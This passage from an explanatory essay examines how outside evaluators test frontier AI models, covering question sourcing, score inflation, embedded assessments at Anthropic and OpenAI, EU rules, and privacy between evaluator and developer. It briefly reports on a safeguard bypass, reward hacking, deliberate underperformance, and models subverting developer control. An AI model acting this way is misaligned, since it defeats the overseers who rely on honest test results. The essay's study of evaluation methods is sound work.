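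The attack and the harness were independent of OpenAI, but the requests weren't. This hardly weakens the finding that the safeguards failed, because a developer's safeguards should, if anything, work best on the kinds of requests the developer has anticipated. If the institute had failed to bypass the safeguards, the result would have been less convincing, because OpenAI may have tuned its filters on similar requests.

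### What can be independent

Other outside assessments differ in how much they share with the developer. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, wrote its own PortBench tasks to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. METR analysed Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December 2026, on terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

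| What can be independent | UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 | CAISI's PortBench test | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | OpenAI | CAISI | Anthropic's records and staff | OpenAI's tests, some of Transluce's own |
| Writing | OpenAI's requests, the institute's attacks | CAISI | Existing benchmarks, METR's interviews | Mostly OpenAI |
| Labelling and grading | Not described by OpenAI | CAISI | Existing scores, METR's analysis | OpenAI's, reviewed by Transluce |
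| Harness | The institute | CAISI | As in the existing scores | OpenAI's equipment, some of Transluce's tools |
| Choice of what to publish | Not described by OpenAI | CAISI | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Transluce, with limits set by OpenAI |
| Funding | Government | Government | No payment, but free use of models | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing |

Only the factors in the first three rows affect inflation from shared collection. Funding and control over publication affect which results readers see. A government body with its own budget can still run a developer's questions, and a paid contractor can write new ones. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "third-party evaluation" whether a score contains the same inflation as the developer's.

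### What each kind of assessment can detect

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes three functions of outside assessment. Confirmation checks the developer's work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or examining the argument that leads from results to safety claims. In robustness assessments, outsiders apply their own methods. Supplementation adds expertise or staff to the developer's testing.

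| Function | What the outsider does | What it can reveal about inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by replication | Reruns the developer's tests | Mistakes and unusually favourable settings, but not leaks or shared collection |
| Confirmation by method review | Examines how the tests work | Likely causes, if the reviewer can see where the training and test data came from |
| Confirmation by holistic review | Checks the reasoning from results to conclusions | Claims that go beyond what the tests measured |
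| Robustness | Applies its own methods | Every kind of inflation, if the questions are new too |
| Supplementation | Builds tests for the developer | Some, until the developer tunes a model on the new tests |

The Frontier Model Forum advises using replication mainly for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. That makes sense for catching mistakes, but replication would not reveal leaked test data, and neither would Epoch AI's check of GPQA-Diamond scores.

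A method review can be useful when outsiders can't run the test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organisations have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the assessors' advice changed the final fine-tuning process. Such a review can improve a test, but the score is still based on the developer's questions.

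Evaluators who check a developer's findings can also disagree with the developer without using any new questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

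### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

In guidance from May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim their test supports: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand an attack, or that it outperforms another model. A safeguard test should use an attack that matches the kind of attacker in the claim, so a claim about resistance to experts requires the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. A weaker attack supports only a narrower claim, and an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

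The guidance lists five threats to validity that evaluators should check for: reward hacking, refusals, leaked questions, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

To avoid leaks, OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts solving it. Reports should also describe the model, settings, tools, harness, safeguards and budget.

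The guidance gives good advice about leaked questions, but it doesn't address test data that was collected together with the training data. Under this guidance, a random split of the developer's own data would count as private. It asks for details of the tasks, but not for who wrote them or whether the same people also supplied training data. With those two facts, readers could tell a held-out split from an independent test.

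OpenAI also does not specify how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. In Anthropic's experiments, training on scenarios similar to the test made scores for misaligned behaviour more misleading than any others.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

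METR's first major report from this work was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evidence as about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

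This estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index. On that index, progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. Testing several companies' models on new tasks could settle this, but further analysis of the same scores probably can't.

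METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but readers can't check most of the evidence it found most informative for them, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

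Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR ran its own evaluations on them. The developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

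| Assessor | What it examines | What it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Its own independent testing, with OpenAI's tools and computing |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own searches, analyses and experiments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Some of its own tools and tests |
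| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own platform for analysing model internals |

Apollo Research, METR and Transluce can run their own tests, but most of their material comes from OpenAI. Transluce's staff will also work on OpenAI's devices, so any questions they bring will pass through OpenAI's systems. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

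OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles from September include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Apollo Research says OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

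Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. These terms are more open than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required an assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

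Critics say the access is much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

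Talking to staff helps evaluators measure score inflation, because employees may know who wrote a test and whether the same contractor supplied training examples. An evaluator with access to both the test and training data could look for duplicates, score each source separately and retrain small classifiers with a source left out. Previously, few outsiders could question staff or run these checks.

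Transluce's pilot comes closest to the missing comparison between a developer's safety tests and a separate set. Transluce can examine OpenAI's tests and run some of its own on the same models. But to measure inflation, it would have to match the behaviours and grading across the two sets, which the published terms don't require.

Even an independent test set cannot solve some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using it internally. Other risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. To assess these, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims.

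### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Article 92 lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice.

The final code, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety and security chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own tests. A company can skip the outside test for a given risk if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed. It can also skip the test if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

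The code defines qualified evaluators by their expertise, information security and willingness to protect confidential information. It doesn't require them to collect their own questions, so a company could apparently comply by having outsiders run tests built from its own material. The code does protect outsiders' questions after a model's release, because companies that give independent evaluators access may not train on the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without permission.

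### Secrets on both sides

Independent questions are hard to keep secret from the company that runs the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the difficulty with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the evaluator's private information and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

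P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator needs to know whether a model's training data contain the test questions. A full check requires the training data and the test in one place, but the model's owner wants to hide the data and the evaluator wants to hide the questions. The owner also wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which may involve watching what the evaluator sends, including the questions.

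The evaluator usually gives up more secrecy than the developer, because its questions go to the developer's servers. For this reason, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI puzzles and kept another set away from commercial servers. Most outside tests are voluntary, so a developer can refuse if it dislikes the evaluator's conditions.

Knowing how a test works can be enough to distort the result. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then changed how the cars controlled emissions. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when its model is being tested and controls the model. It could also supply one version for testing and sell another. Giving each version a permanent identifier would make such a swap easier to detect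 without revealing how the model works.

Contracts are the simplest protection for the evaluator's questions. A developer can promise not to store the prompts or train on them, and OpenAI says it has provided "zero-data retention where needed". But evaluators may have no way to verify that a company is keeping its promise.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss stronger remedies, including a trusted intermediary that could see both sides' information and disclose only what each needs. Developers would have to give up some control under this arrangement. Cryptography could in principle prove that a test followed certain rules without revealing its contents, but existing proposals protect the model and let its owner see the whole audit. The researchers also knew of no method for proving that a company isn't recording an evaluator's prompts.

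The third remedy is secure hardware, which runs the model and the test where neither side can read the other's data. An early demonstration could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Google's more recent pilot with a Gemini Flash Lite model shows that the general approach can work with a commercial model. The approach is less suited to investigations that require studying the model's internals.

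Too much secrecy can also make a test worse. METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic later said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then have to rediscover some things the company already knows.

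Evaluators can also withhold only part of a test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government evaluators, recommends publishing some questions and keeping the rest as a control. It warns that developers can generate new training examples from the published questions, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share. Because both parts come from the same collection, comparing them can reveal leaks but not the effects of having collected them together.

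### How NIST tests face recognition

Evaluators of face recognition software have long had a way to keep their test data private. Developers send NIST, the US standards agency, their software in compiled form, which doesn't expose the source code. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs from sources such as visa applications and police records. The developers receive the results but never see the images. NIST also limits how often they can submit new versions, which slows adaptive overfitting.

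These large, varied collections can reveal failures that a company's own test might miss. For a 2019 report on demographic effects, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Many algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not. Differences in training data are a plausible explanation, although the study wasn't designed to test it. If that explanation is right, a developer whose training and test photographs came from the same population could easily have overlooked the problem.

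CAISI's tests of downloadable Chinese models resemble this arrangement, because the agency runs them on its own servers. The leading American companies won't ordinarily hand over their models. Unlike face recognition programs, which are small enough to run on ordinary computers, frontier models need specialised equipment, and their parameters are very valuable to competitors.

The method also has limits. NIST tests each program on a fixed task, whereas frontier models use tools and take many steps. The public can't check the images for mistakes. If NIST draws on the same government sources for years, its results can't show how well a program would work on very different photographs.

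### What independent questions cost

Collecting good questions takes a lot of work. Even GSM1k, which covers only school math, needed several rounds of checking. Tests of biological or cyber dangers need specialists, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can assess models rigorously and securely. METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, while relying heavily on existing data.

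High costs lead to small tests, which make scores imprecise. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87% would be only weak evidence that it is better.

How an evaluator spends its budget matters as much as the number of questions. Suppose a model answers about 90% of questions correctly and, as in the earlier theoretical example, its accuracy varies between sources with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

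| Outside test | 95% margin of error for new sources |
|---|---|
| 500 questions from one group of writers | 10.1 points |
| 5,000 questions from one group of writers | 9.8 points |
| 50 questions from each of ten groups | 4.1 points |

Collecting ten times as many questions from the same group of writers barely reduces the margin of error. Spreading the same number of questions across ten groups instead of one cuts it by more than half, though recruiting and supervising the additional groups costs more.

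Tests also become less useful over time. Some correct answers change, as with the network's example of a question about the current prime minister of Canada. Models improve until a test no longer distinguishes between them, and running it repeatedly may expose the questions. Keeping the questions secret slows this exposure but, as with PortBench, prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

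### The case for a well-kept internal split

An internal split avoids many of these costs. A developer can set aside 10,000 items almost for free, test every version of a model on them and study each mistake. It can do this during training, long before most outsiders get access to the model.

Such a split works well for routine decisions, such as whether an update has made a filter worse. If both versions were trained on the same sources, they gain roughly the same advantage on the test, and comparing their scores largely cancels it out. The comparison fails when the update consists of more training on material like the test, as in Anthropic's honeypot experiments.

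How a developer splits the data also matters. It can assign whole writers, customers or websites to either training or testing, so that the same person's habits don't appear in both. It can remove duplicates, report scores for each source separately and, as Fomin did, leave each source out of training in turn. It can also withhold part of the data and use it only once, just before release.

These precautions can expose much of the inflation before an outside evaluator arrives, but they can't provide a source that nobody at the company thought of or a different view of what counts as harmful. An outside evaluator with a budget for 500 questions would do best to spend it on questions that draw on such sources or views.
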